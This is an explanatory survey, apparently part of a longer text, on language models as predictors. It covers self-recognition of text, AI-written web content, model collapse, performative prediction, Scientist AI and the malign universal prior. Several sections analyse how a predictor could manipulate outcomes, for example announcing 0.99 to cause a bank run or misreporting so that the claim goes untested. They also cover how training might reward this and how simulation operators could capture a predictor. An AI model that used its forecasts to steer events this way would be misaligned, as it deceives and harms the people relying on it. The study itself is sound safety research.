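Models recognize their own text better when they have evidence beyond its style. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, found that some frontier models can partly tell when someone has inserted text into their side of a conversation. In *Detecting Foreign Content in Self-Generated Text*, six frontier models located altered passages in their own stories more often than chance, though less well in longer stories.

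### Which character wrote it

When a model writes as a pirate, it isn't obvious whether it should later recognise the text as its own. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct summarise 30 news articles as each of 22 characters. The model then read the summaries, either as one of these characters or as its usual self, the Assistant, and said whether it had written them.

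The Assistant gave a probability of about 0.85 to having written its own summaries, 0.89 to having written the librarian's, and 0.05 to having written the pirate's, although the same network had written them all. Each character claimed its own text more strongly than any other character did. So the model recognises something closer to a character's style than to the output of a particular network. This may also be why base models fail to recognise their own output, since they have no default character whose text they could claim.

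Certainty alone doesn't explain the answers. The model could predict famous passages such as the Declaration of Independence very well, but correctly denied writing them.

Some judgements were oddly lopsided. As the pirate, the model claimed the dragon's summaries as its own with probability 0.97, but as the dragon it claimed the pirate's with probability 0.30. For characters as distinctive as these, the best predictor of whether the model claimed a text was how much less uncertain it was about the text when reading as that character than as the Assistant. G. tried replacing the Assistant with each of the 22 characters, but none worked as well across the distinctive ones.

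G. suggests that the model is weighing two hypotheses, that the current character wrote the text and that the Assistant did. This would be the same kind of inference about a text's source that explains learning from examples. The evidence consists of correlations in one model. When G. used the rule to predict the answers of characters left out of the analysis, the correlation was only 0.47.

### AI text on the web

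A model's output can also end up in a predictor's training data. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran AI detectors on 5.1 million pages that Common Crawl had archived since 2019. They estimate that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and has grown by 8.1 points a year since.

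Other estimates differ widely, partly because they count different things. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found signs of AI writing in 10% of English pages from July 2026. Both teams used the same detector, but Bestvater and colleagues counted the pages it flagged, while Visokay and colleagues added a second detector for English and corrected for missed pages and false alarms. Visokay and colleagues found more AI text in English than in other languages, so the focus on English can't explain the lower figure. The higher estimate is probably closer, but it depends heavily on how well the researchers know their detectors' error rates.

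New web pages contain much more AI text than old ones. A Pew Research Center study by Bestvater and colleagues found AI text in over a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release, although Pew notes that only 10–15% of pages carry a date. The company Graphite found that AI wrote about half of new articles from November 2024 on, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). AI text also reaches models through search. *RAG Collapse* (2026) classified 42.7% of the pages that ChatGPT cited in June 2026 as AI-generated.

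The share of AI text in a training set depends on filtering, so none of these figures measures it directly. AI text ranges from 11.6% of pages on the best-connected websites to 27.5% on the least connected, so a filter that favours well-known sites would remove some of it. But Olmo 3's quality filter used chatbot conversations as examples of good writing, so it may well favour AI text.

As AI text becomes more common, a predictor should more often infer that an AI wrote the prompt. Finding a feature that is twice as common in AI text as in human text would raise a 1% probability of an AI author to 2%, but a 24% probability to 39%. Hubinger and colleagues add that better AI systems also change the inference. An exceptionally strong chess game was evidence of exceptional human players in 1990, but of a computer by 2022.

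An early GPT-3.5 model gave a possible example when it ended an article about the future of AI by stating that an AI writer had written it. When the article instead began with the words "This article was written by", the model named "Sophia". The model may have detected that its own article read like an AI's, but some earlier assistant training could also have biased it towards saying so.

### Copies of copies

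People have worried for years that models trained on other models' output will get steadily worse, a problem researchers call model collapse. The coin sentences show how this could happen. A model is trained on 100 sentences in which 70% of the coins land heads, and then it writes 100 new ones. The next model is trained on only those, and the process repeats.

Each model matches its training text perfectly, but a sample of 100 rarely contains exactly 70 heads. The next model might learn 66% or 75%, and the one after it trains on text written at that new rate. Nothing pulls the number back towards 70%. Eventually, some sample will contain only heads or only tails, and every later model will write only that.

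Rare things disappear first. A word that occurs in 1% of sentences has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 100 sentences, and once it is gone, later models cannot recover it.

The process depends on discarding the old text. If each new model instead trains on everything so far, including the original 100 sentences, the second batch makes up half of the total, the third a third, and so on, so each batch can shift the frequency less than the one before. The variances of these shifts shrink as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, which add up to a finite number. However many models follow, the typical error (the standard deviation) never exceeds 5.9 percentage points, compared with 4.6 for the original sample alone.

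Fresh human text also limits the error. If 10 of every 100 sentences are new reports by people, the typical error levels off at about 10 points.

Experimental results match this arithmetic. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each successor on the previous model's output. Quality fell with each generation, but much less when they kept a tenth of the original text in the training data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same year that models avoided collapse when machine-written text was added to the real data instead of replacing it.

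The web is closer to the second case, because old pages mostly stay up and people keep writing. But the training distribution can change even if models avoid collapse. If AI systems write a quarter of the text, a model that matches that text will reproduce their habits a quarter of the time. Bestvater and colleagues found that em dashes have become about twice as frequent on web pages since 2023.

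### Reading about AI

People also write about AI systems, and a model predicting an AI's words can use what it has read about them. In a 2023 experiment, Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned models on descriptions of invented chatbots, including one that always answers in German. The training text contained no examples of its answers. When prompted to reply as that chatbot, a model could answer in German, but only if the training had included many paraphrases of the description.

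In 2026, Tice and colleagues tested whether descriptions of AI in pretraining data shape how a model portrays an AI, using models with 6.9 billion parameters. Adding documents about AI systems that behave badly made the models choose harmful actions more often when they answered as an AI. Adding documents about well-behaved AI systems cut the rate of harmful choices from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened these effects but didn't remove them. This is good evidence that such descriptions can matter, but the researchers added the documents in large quantities, so the study doesn't show how much the ordinary mix of news and science fiction matters.

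A model's training text about AI can also be out of date. When Bai and colleagues asked models to name the author of a passage, 94–98% of the answers were GPT or Claude models, which had written only 40% of the passages. The researchers suspect this is partly because those names are prominent in the training text, but they couldn't test it. GPT-5 rejected its own name on the list, reasoning that OpenAI hadn't released GPT-5 yet, which was true when people wrote its training text.

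## Predictions that influence what they predict

People read what models write and sometimes act on it, so a prediction can change the event it is about. Perdomo and colleagues named this performative prediction in 2020. For example, *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* describes how a low credit score makes borrowing more expensive, which makes the borrower more likely to run out of money. The predictions in the coin examples had no such effect, because a coin lands the same way whatever a model predicts.

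Let p be the probability that a predictor announces for an event, and f(p) the event's probability once people have heard the announcement. A prediction is self-consistent, or a fixed point, if f(p) = p, meaning that the announced probability is correct after the announcement has had its effect.

### A run on a bank

The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 and illustrated it with a bank run. Suppose a newspaper publishes a model's estimate of the chance that a bank will fail this week. If the estimate is below one half, depositors stay calm and the bank fails with probability 0.05. Otherwise, they rush to withdraw their money and the bank fails with probability 0.99.

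| Announced probability | Actual probability | Expected loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.06 |

Both 0.05 and 0.99 are self-consistent, but announcing 0.99 makes a run nearly certain, whereas announcing 0.05 leaves more doubt about the outcome. A predictor that picks the announcement with the lowest expected loss will therefore announce 0.99 and cause the run. Its forecast is honest and well calibrated, so checking its accuracy wouldn't reveal a problem.

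Sometimes no prediction is self-consistent. Suppose the government rescues any bank whose announced risk of failure is 0.50 or more, so that the bank fails with probability 0.05 after such an announcement and 0.90 after a lower one. No announcement can then match the bank's actual risk. Announcing 0.50 gives the lowest loss, although the actual risk is then only 0.05.

The sudden jump at one half causes this problem. If the actual probability changes continuously with the announced one, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees at least one self-consistent prediction. Economists used that theorem in 1954 to argue that correct public forecasts are possible.

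### Why honest scoring stops working

A scoring rule is strictly proper if forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting what they believe. The cross-entropy loss used to train language models is strictly proper. This guarantee depends on the forecaster being unable to influence the event, an assumption McCarthy stated in 1956. According to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), most work on scoring rules still makes this assumption.

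*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) drops the assumption and finds that the best-scoring prediction is usually not self-consistent. Suppose depositors react gradually, so that when the predictor announces a probability p of failure, the bank fails with probability 0.2 + p/2. The only self-consistent prediction is 0.40, with an expected loss of 0.67 nats. Announcing about 0.18 lowers the expected loss to 0.64 nats, although the bank's actual risk is then 0.29.

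Announcing 0.39 instead of 0.40 lowers the bank's actual risk to 0.395. The mismatch between the announced and actual risk adds about 0.00005 nats to the expected loss, but the outcome is now slightly less uncertain, which reduces the loss by about 0.002 nats. Near the honest prediction, the increase grows with the square of the misreport's size, while the reduction grows in proportion to its size, so a small misreport in the right direction nearly always lowers the expected loss.

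Oesterheld and colleagues proved a general version of this for smooth, strictly proper scoring rules. If one draws f at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best prediction has zero probability of being self-consistent, unless it assigns some outcome a probability of zero.

They also calculated how large the errors can get. With two outcomes and the logarithmic score, their bound implies that the announced probability can be off by at most 0.22 times the slope of f. The gradual bank run has a slope of one half and reaches that limit, with an error of 0.11. In simulations with five outcomes and a different score, the best predictions were on average a distance of 0.10 from the true probabilities.

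With two outcomes, a proper scoring rule can make the error as small as desired, but the stakes become extremely uneven. A human forecaster might have millions of dollars at stake for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, found a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate, but in a model with only two outcomes and with audits.

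### Ignoring, forecasting or using an influence

Suppose the depositors in the original example are already nervous, and the bank would fail with probability 0.60 if nobody published an estimate. A low estimate would still calm them, and a high one would still start a run.

| How the predictor treats its influence | Announcement | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Forecasts it | 0.05 or 0.99 | As announced |
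| Uses it | 0.99 | As announced |

A predictor that ignores its influence gives the answer that would be right if nobody read it, and starts a run by accident. One that forecasts its influence looks for a number that will still be right after publication. It might start with a guess, work out what would happen if that guess were published, and revise until the number stops changing. A first guess of 0.60 leads to 0.99, and a first guess of 0.30 leads to 0.05. A predictor that uses its influence compares these two self-consistent answers and announces 0.99 because it gives a lower loss.

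All three can cause the same bank run, so one bad outcome isn't enough to tell them apart. The gradual bank run is a better test because a predictor that only forecasts its influence announces 0.40, while one that uses that influence announces 0.18.

A predictor is consequence-blind if, when choosing what to predict, it ignores how its predictions affect their own accuracy. This includes predictors that only forecast their influence as well as those that don't model it at all, because neither kind chooses a prediction for being easier to get right.

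### What training on existing text rewards

Training documents already exist when the model predicts them, so its predictions can't influence them. A predictor that ignores its own influence, one that forecasts it and one that uses it therefore all make the same predictions on these documents and get the same loss.

For this reason, *How LLMs are and are not myopic* describes the training of language models as consequence-blind. It adds that the models still look ahead in some ways. They represent what may come later in a document, and training adjusts their earlier computations to help predict later tokens as well as the next one, but none of this can change the document.

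Equal losses alone don't show that a predictor that uses its influence is unlikely, just as they don't show which of the four readings is right.

The best argument that a model is unlikely to use its influence is that doing so takes extra machinery. The model would have to estimate the effects of several possible announcements and choose among them. On existing text, this always gives the same answer as simply predicting, so it uses up capacity for no gain. *The Scientist AI*, from LawZero, a nonprofit that works on AI that predicts without acting, makes a related point about goals. It contrasts a chess engine, which chooses moves in order to win, with a model fitted to human text, which isn't goal-directed as a predictor.

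Alignment researchers argued about this before large language models were widely used. Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) is about whether a general prediction machine would start to bring about what it predicts. John Maxwell replied in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic* (2019) that it wouldn't by default, because current learning algorithms treat themselves as separate from the world they model. That is plausible for a simple predictor, but a language model is trained on a lot of text about language models and could learn that people act on what language models write.

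Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, lists four ways in which a predictor might nevertheless come to use its influence:

- It searches over possible predictions and picks the one with the best expected score.
- Something other than gradient descent selects it, such as competition between companies.
- It learns from historical data, and then generalises badly once it knows that it can affect outcomes.
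- Its developers don't train it by gradient-based updates at all.

Only the search and the bad generalisation could come from ordinary pretraining, and both require the model to optimise its score in a situation that training never included. This is possible, and Hubinger and colleagues didn't rule out an agent that minimises its loss. But there is no evidence that pretraining produces one, and such an agent would need mechanisms that had never improved its score during training.

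The risk is greater when developers train on events that the model's own predictions have affected, and it depends on the training method. An ordinary gradient update treats the outcome as given and moves the prediction towards it. In the original bank example, if the model announces 0.05, the bank fails about 5% of the time, so these updates leave the prediction where it is. Reinforcement learning tries different announcements and keeps whichever scores best. After trying 0.99 a few times, it would switch to that announcement because the loss is lower.

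Oesterheld and colleagues make the same distinction more generally. Under suitable conditions, gradient updates that hold the outcome fixed lead to self-consistent predictions, without favouring the ones that are easiest to get right. Methods that estimate the total effect of a prediction on its score lead to the manipulative optimum. Choosing between finished models can also lead to it. If a company runs two forecasters and keeps the one with the better record, it will keep the one whose predictions cause bank runs.

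*How LLMs are and are not myopic* warns that its argument breaks down when models train on AI-generated text, which is now common on the web. A model's output today can affect what a later model has to predict. But that text is fixed by the time the later model trains on it, so making the web more predictable would give models an advantage only if developers kept choosing the line of models whose output had that effect.

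A base model can also produce manipulative predictions that serve no goal of its own. Some people who write about banks want to start or stop a run, and a model that continues their text well will write as they do. Hubinger and colleagues allow for this when they assume that pure predictors never act to make their later predictions easier, "unless they are predicting an agent that would do that".

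### Making predictors compete

One remedy is to ask for a separate prediction for each way people might respond. A bank regulator could ask how likely the bank is to survive if it gets a loan, and how likely if it doesn't. The prediction influences the outcome only through the response, so fixing the response removes that influence.

But the regulator will then choose a response based on the predictions, which gives the predictor a new way to influence events. Hudson gives an example from Othman and Sandholm (2010) that can be applied to the bank. Suppose the bank survives with probability 0.50 with the loan and 0.25 without it. If the predictor reports both probabilities accurately, the regulator makes the loan, and the predictor's expected loss is 0.69 nats. If it instead reports only a 0.20 chance of survival with the loan, the regulator refuses the loan, so the false prediction is never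 tested. The expected loss is then 0.56 nats, because the bank's failure is easier to predict without the loan.

Hudson's solution uses at least two predictors and gives each one its own score minus the average score of the others. Refusing the loan makes prediction easier for every predictor, so none gains on its rivals. A predictor that lies about the loan also gives the others a chance to beat it by telling the truth. Hudson proved that in every equilibrium the decision-maker picks the best option and all the predictors report honestly on that option. The main proof assumes that the predictors know the true probabilities, which real forecasters don't.

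Hudson also tested the idea by training models in a toy environment. Models trained to compete didn't learn to manipulate, even where the environment rewarded it. When a model had already learned to manipulate, competition removed the behavior faster and more completely than removing the reward alone. Manipulation can evidently persist after the incentive for it is gone, so later training on harmless data may not be enough to fix a manipulative predictor. These were toy models, though, and we can infer little from them about whether a large language model would learn to manipulate in the first place.

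### Asking about a world without the prediction

Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017) proposed a counterfactual oracle, which predicts what would happen if nobody saw its answer. A device erases some answers at random before anyone reads them, and developers score the oracle only on those. Since nobody has read the scored answers, the oracle can't improve its score by manipulating readers.

This makes scores scarce, since a device that erases 1% of answers provides only 100 scores for 10,000 questions. A more basic problem is that each answer describes what happens if nobody reads it, so it never describes the reader's own situation. The oracle would answer 0.60 for the nervous depositors' bank, and publishing that answer would start a run. Counterfactual training does not reward a predictor for using its influence, but someone still has to consider what happens when people hear the answer.

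Another approach is to ask only about the past, since no announcement can change whether a bank lost money last year. Treutlein's proposal to score models only on text that doesn't depend on their predictions has the same advantage, and ordinary pretraining already comes close to doing this.

Even a model's answers about the past can influence what it predicts. If a model says that a bank probably hid losses last year, auditors may investigate. The audit wouldn't change the losses, but it could change what people write about them, so a model that predicts records rather than facts can still affect its own accuracy. People also mostly want forecasts, so a model trained only on the past has to generalise to questions about the future, which is one of Hudson's four routes to manipulation.

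### Consequence-invariant training

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose letting a predictor forecast its own influence without giving it any reason to use that influence. Their system, Scientist AI, estimates the probability that a given statement is true. Its training data mark people's claims differently from established facts.

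The main requirement is that training never rewards or selects a predictor because of what its answers cause. The objective depends only on a fixed dataset and a prior, and developers must not choose between saved versions of the model by how accurate they were after release. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the danger with a footballer who plays for Brazil, predicts that Brazil will lose, and then plays badly on purpose so that his prediction comes true.

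The predictor still has to answer questions about its own effects. It treats releasing an answer as an intervention, like the choice of a box in the prize example. A predictor inside the world also has to predict its own predictions, and then its predictions about those. Bengio and colleagues build up the set of possible statements in layers so that the definition doesn't become circular. Meulemans and colleagues (2025) study embedded predictors in a setting with several learning agents.

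A separate program, the scaffold, decides what to release. It looks for a self-consistent answer and, if there are several, chooses between them by written rules that people can inspect. It also compares the risk of harm from releasing the answer with the risk from releasing nothing. With the nervous depositors, releasing 0.99 would raise the log odds of failure by 4.2 compared with releasing nothing, so the scaffold should withhold it. It could publish 0.05 instead, which is just as self-consistent and keeps the bank open. The whole system still steers events, but by an explicit rule.

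Bengio and colleagues also give a formal test of whether a predictor favours some futures over others. If futures that the prior treats as equally likely are swapped, the predictor's answers should swap in the same way. In their example, a marker moves randomly left or right along a number line. The chance that it moves right equals the probability the predictor gives, as long as that is between 25% and 75%, so every prediction in that range is self-fulfilling.

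To steer the marker to position 5, a predictor could announce 75% whenever the marker is to the left of 5 and 25% whenever it is to the right. The swap rules this out, because a predictor that announces 75% at position 3 must announce 25% at position −3, which pushes the marker away from 5. But even in this simple world, invariance prevents only some kinds of steering. A predictor can still pull the marker towards zero from both sides, because that behaviour is its own mirror image.

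Their safety theorem concerns predictors that are dangerous even with the scaffold's checks. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it would raise the log odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit, compared with never answering. The theorem sorts predictors into bands by their training loss and states that, at every step of training,

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training starts, and C is the most that training can multiply that share within a band. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

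The proof is short because it assumes that a finite C exists. Its bound is useful only if C × R is small, which the proof does not show. Bengio and colleagues argue that C should be small because training contains no signal that points towards dangerous predictors, and that R should be tiny because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In their illustration, a chatbot can harm 100 users only if the predictor wrongly approves 100 messages to each of them. If each error had a 1% chance and all were independent, the probability of all 10,000 errors would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

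They say that the theorem doesn't rely on independence, but independence is what makes the number so small. If one learned habit, such as favouring whatever makes the future easier to predict, produced all 10,000 errors, the errors would be no rarer than the habit. Nobody can calculate C or R directly. Searching for dangerous predictors could show that R is too large, but failing to find any wouldn't prove that it is small.

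The argument also leaves out harms that a single mistake can cause. A predictor can start the bank run by misjudging the effect of just one announcement, and there is no reason to think such predictors are rare. The theorem doesn't cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse either.

Scientist AI is so far a set of requirements rather than a working system, and Bengio and colleagues don't want to build it from an existing language model. Ordinary pretraining already meets the informal version of their main requirement, as long as developers don't select models by how the models' published predictions turned out. But Scientist AI is supposed to estimate whether a bank will fail, while a pretrained model predicts how text about the bank continues.

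## Whether a predictor could conclude it is in a simulation

On the matching-stream reading, the origin of the data is also unknown, and the possible sources are not limited to things people could have built. One possibility is a computer simulation of our world, run by someone who can change it at any time.

Suppose a predictor reads a long log of coin tosses. The log could come from a laboratory, or from a perfect simulation of that laboratory whose operators will make every coin land heads from next Tuesday. Until Tuesday, both hypotheses give every toss the same probability, so the log can't change the odds between them. The forecast for Tuesday therefore depends entirely on the odds the predictor started with.

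Hubinger and colleagues call this problem anthropic capture. The name comes from anthropic reasoning, which draws conclusions from the fact that one exists and observes what one does. A captured predictor might continue an ordinary document with text in which the simulation's operators suddenly alter the world. Operators who wanted to influence the predictor's users could make it predict almost anything by changing what happens in the simulation.

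A predictor could conclude it is in a simulation because it gives simulations a high probability from the start, or because it sees an improbable prompt. Suppose the initial probability is one in a billion, and the prompt includes a one-in-a-trillion coincidence, such as a random number generator producing exactly the number people had hoped for. If operators would arrange that coincidence in one simulation out of 1,000, the odds of simulation to reality become even (10⁻⁹ × 10⁻³ to 10⁻¹²). Adding more evidence to the prompt doesn't solve this, since operators could simulate that evidence too.

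### A prior over every program

The main reason to expect a high initial probability is an argument that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano published in 2016 and Xu (2020) expanded in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. The argument concerns the universal prior, an ideal method for predicting any sequence of symbols. The method weights every program for some general-purpose computer, halving the weight for each extra bit of length. To predict what follows 0101, it compares the total weight of the programs that print 01010 with the total weight of those that print 01011.

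*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives the version for hypotheses that assign probabilities:

ξ(x) = Σᵢ 2^(−K(i)) × σᵢ(x)

Here σᵢ(x) is the probability that hypothesis i assigns to the sequence x, and K(i) is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies the hypothesis. If the true process is on the list and takes K bits to specify, then ξ(x) is at least 2^(−K) times the true probability. The predictor's total loss is therefore at most K bits more than the true process's, no matter how long the sequence is.

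No computer can calculate this prior exactly. Christiano claims that even the exact prior would be unsafe to rely on, because some of the shortest programs contain someone with a stake in the forecast.

Xu illustrates how this could happen with an invented programming language in which programmers must type every character of code ten times, but quoted text only once. The shortest way to write almost any program is to put ordinary Python in quotation marks and tell the computer to run it. If the invented language had security features that Python lacks, nearly all the shortest programs would bypass them. Similarly, the shortest program that predicts what a person will type next might simulate a simpler universe whose inhabitants simulate ours. Such a program could take a long time to run, but the universal prior would not count that against it.

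### Simple universes with reasoners in them

Xu's example of a simple universe is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few rules. Programmers have written it in 6 to 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu allows about 4 bytes for the rules, 8 for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and 2 for which cell to read and how often. With some margin, that comes to roughly 16 bytes, and Xu gives a range of 10 to 1,000.

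The 8 bytes, which describe an 8×8 square of cells, are a guess. Some patterns of that size grow forever, but nobody has seen one produce anything intelligent. Wyeth (*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, 2025) adds that life probably has to appear fairly early, because the program must also specify when to look, and very late times can take many bits to describe. Xu replies that some enormous numbers have short descriptions.

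This premise is still the easiest to accept, because our own universe seems to have fairly simple laws and contains people who write about the universal prior.

### Influencing a forecast from inside

A program that simulates a universe also has to read its output from somewhere in it. Xu imagines one that simulates ours and, every hour from the year 2100, prints 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 if there isn't. People could control that program's output by moving iron. A civilisation that wanted to influence the universal prior would write its message in the places that are simplest to describe.

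Critics object that the inhabitants can't see the output. They can't learn from their physics which cell the program reads, or whether it prints the cell's value or the opposite. Christiano answers that they don't need to know, because they can write the message in a great many places with little effort. Most of those places won't be the right one, but most ways of reading data out of our universe don't match any particular camera on Earth either. Christiano thinks the deliberate messages have a huge advantage, but this is an intuition, and neither side has calculated the fraction that would match in each case.

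The blogger nostalgebraist raises a harder problem in *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024). To steer a forecast, the inhabitants of a simulated universe have to work out who is using it and for what. No program can compute the universal prior, so they can't simulate someone using it, and they could influence the prior without being able to predict the effects. They could predict the effects of a practical approximation, but they couldn't influence it, because anyone who needs an answer in reasonable time will prefer fast programs, and a program that simulates a whole universe before printing anything is extremely slow.

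One commenter correctly replied that steering something takes less knowledge than reproducing it. For example, an expert on a panel of ten can guess what will persuade a government without building a copy of the government. But nostalgebraist points out that this prior would contain programs that reason about the prior itself, and that small errors in such a loop can change the result completely. So the argument might hold for the ideal prior without holding even roughly for an approximation.

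### Reasons to bother

The inhabitants would also need a motive. Xu suggests they might want resources in other universes, and could get them by influencing a decision such as which program we run next. But they would have to care about places they can never visit or observe, which Wyeth suspects is a philosophical mistake. They would also have to use computing power on other people's universes instead of their own.

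Rival civilisations' attempts to influence decisions through the universal prior might cancel out. Xu replies that the simplest universe could have most of the weight, or that 100 rivals could each try with a probability of 1%, so that they rarely clash. But if everyone distrusts the universal prior, nobody will use it for decisions, so these civilisations will have no decisions to influence.

The premise doesn't require most civilisations to try. If one in 1,000 does, the hypothesis takes only about 10 more bits to specify. Whether that matters depends on how many bits separate it from competing hypotheses.

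### Which hypothesis is shorter

The plain hypothesis, that the predictor is not in a simulation, has to specify our laws of physics, the universe's starting conditions, and which of the universe's countless possible data streams the predictor is reading. If simulators copied every stream in proportion to its ordinary weight, the simulation hypothesis would always be longer, because it would have to specify all of this plus the simulators' own universe.

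The simulators can ignore streams that nobody uses for decisions. Xu guesses that they would care about between one universe in a million and one in a billion, and about one decision in 1,000. Concentrating on those would multiply the weight of each by 10⁹ to 10¹², or 30 to 40 bits. The simulation hypothesis is shorter only if the simulators' universe takes fewer bits than that to describe.

| Estimate of the simulators' universe | Cost | Saving | Shorter hypothesis |
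|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano: a weight of one in a million to one in a billion | 20–30 bits | 30–40 bits | Simulation, by up to 20 bits |
| Xu: 16 bytes | 128 bits | 30–40 bits | Plain, by 88–98 bits |

The two figures aren't quite comparable, because Christiano counts only programs that do something interesting. Still, a crude comparison using Xu's figures makes the plain hypothesis more than 10²⁶ times as likely as the simulation hypothesis. Xu doesn't combine the figures this way, and concludes that simulators probably control a non-trivial share of the prior. Xu also suggests that the observations behind an important decision contain at least a megabyte of information. If a thousandth of that were needed to establish that the decision is important, the simulation hypothesis would save 8,000 bits and be far more likely than the plain one. The answer therefore depends on quantities that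 nobody can estimate to within hundreds of bits.

Wyeth was sceptical of the argument but was partly persuaded by the number of bits needed to specify the data stream. The universal prior treats the predictor as something outside the universe, so the plain hypothesis, which involves no simulators, needs extra bits to specify that the data come from a sensor on an inhabited planet and not from the inside of a star. The simulation hypothesis avoids most of these extra bits because simulators only care about decision-makers. But any real predictor is part of the universe it predicts, so it should already expect to be running on a computer.

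The simulation hypothesis also loses weight each time it predicts an intervention that doesn't happen. Wei Dai, in a reply that Wyeth quotes, suggests that simulators could keep its weight up by restarting the simulation from the latest real observations. Wyeth answers that the hypothesis also has to specify when the intervention will happen. Few moments have a short description, so the predictor should eventually learn that it isn't in this sort of simulation, though this might take many years. Wyeth guesses that the prior probably isn't malign in practice.

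A review published with Xu's essay objects that the guarantee on total loss solves the problem given enough data, because in any computable world, simulators who keep distorting predictions will lose to the true hypothesis. This objection works where people can check the answers and survive the errors. But the guarantee limits only the total error, so simulators could predict perfectly for years and then lie once about something important. If the true process takes 1,000 bits to specify, the limit is 1,000 bits of extra loss. Giving a probability of 1% to something that then happens adds 6.6 bits of loss, so the guarantee allows about 150 such mistakes.

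### Fixed and open-ended cameras

These concerns apply to the matching-stream reading because its prior over collection processes, p(C), includes simulated ones. On the collection reading, the model predicts what one particular physical process collects, and a simulated web crawler is a different process even if it collects identical text. Hubinger and colleagues allow such a model to be uncertain about details, such as when the crawl stopped, as long as the possibilities are limited to physical processes that exist today.

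A simulated Earth would have web crawlers too, so a model that predicts "what the crawler would collect" is protected only if simulated crawlers don't count as the crawler. Matolcsi (2024) argues in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* that the danger doesn't depend on the universal prior. In Matolcsi's story, humanity asks an honest oracle whether its president will, in ten years, approve of having gone to war with some aliens. Ordinary calculation favours war, but the oracle also considers the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that we may be living in a simulation. If it concluded that it was probably in a simulation whose operators punish war, its honest forecast would favour surrender.

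The protection of a fixed camera might also be hard to get from training if, as Hubinger and colleagues suspect, the simplest predictor is an open-ended search over data streams. A fixed camera needs extra information about which streams to exclude. They also worry that the shortest way to supply that information is a model with its own goal, which settles during use on whichever interpretation of its data gives it the most power. They suggest making data collection as simple to describe as possible, so that specifying the right camera takes fewer extra bits.

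One objection is that considering simulations never lowers the training loss, so a network gains nothing by devoting capacity to them. Hubinger and colleagues agree that this is a reason for hope, but reply that a sufficiently general search would include simulations as a side effect. The objection therefore depends on whether training would produce such a search.

### What is simple for a network

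Hubinger and colleagues measure simplicity by how much one would have to add to a model that already represents the world well. "Find whatever process fits the data" is a short addition. But the length of a description can be a poor guide to what a network can learn. A program that factors 49990139543 by trying every possible divisor takes a few lines, but it may have to try more than 200,000 numbers. A transformer runs a fixed number of layers for each token, so it can't finish that search before predicting the next one. It could much more easily store a long list of products and their factors. A program that searches every process that could have generated the internet is also short, but it would take far longer to run.

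The speed prior adds running time to the ideal theory. It divides a program's weight by the number of steps it takes, so a program that needs 10³⁰ steps loses about 100 bits. This penalises simulated civilisations, which have to evolve, discover physics and simulate other universes before they can predict anything. It also penalises the plain hypothesis in its literal form, because simulating our own universe from the beginning takes too long as well. Fast approximations do best, like the single number that tracks the weather in the umbrella diary. Xu relays Hubinger's warning that this penalty may not be enough, since a fast program can find and run another program that isn't under the same pressure to be fast.

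Other measures of a network's simplicity include the size of its weights and how smoothly its output changes with its input. Nobody has shown that an open-ended search over data sources is simpler than a fixed camera by either measure, so the claim that training favours the search is unsupported for real networks.

### From ideal induction to gradient descent

Gradient descent makes small changes to one set of weights to reduce the loss on the training text, rather than starting with a list of all programs and eliminating the ones that fail. Anthropic capture in a network would require those changes to build a mechanism that represents possible origins of the data, including simulations, and uses the result to make predictions. In the discussion under Xu's essay, a defender of the universal-prior argument accepts that the argument is unlikely to matter much in realistic cases, because a predictor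 that relies on hypotheses much smarter than itself is using its computing power badly.

Another review published with the essay disagrees. It argues that the attack needs only a preference for simple explanations, hypotheses that are directly about the predictor's own observations, and enough reasoning ability to work out which universes are likely to contain simulators. The predictor wouldn't have to simulate anyone, because it could reason about what simulators would want, as these essays do. A language model can write out that reasoning because versions of it are on the web, but this is ordinary text prediction and doesn't show that the argument affects the model's other predictions.

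None of these works tests experimentally whether a trained network gives weight to a simulated origin for its data. Two results bear on the question indirectly. Xie and colleagues' networks failed on concepts absent from training, and base Llama 3.1 treated oddly split words as misspellings. In both cases, the models seem to be doing something more like choosing among known sources than searching through all possible ones, but neither experiment was designed to test this, and a more capable model might search more widely.

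An experimenter could test the preference for short programs by training a network on sequences generated by a complicated process. A much shorter program would generate the same sequences throughout training but different ones afterwards. If the network's later predictions matched the shorter program, that would support one step of the argument, but the steps about simulators and their motives would remain untested.

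### Recognising a test

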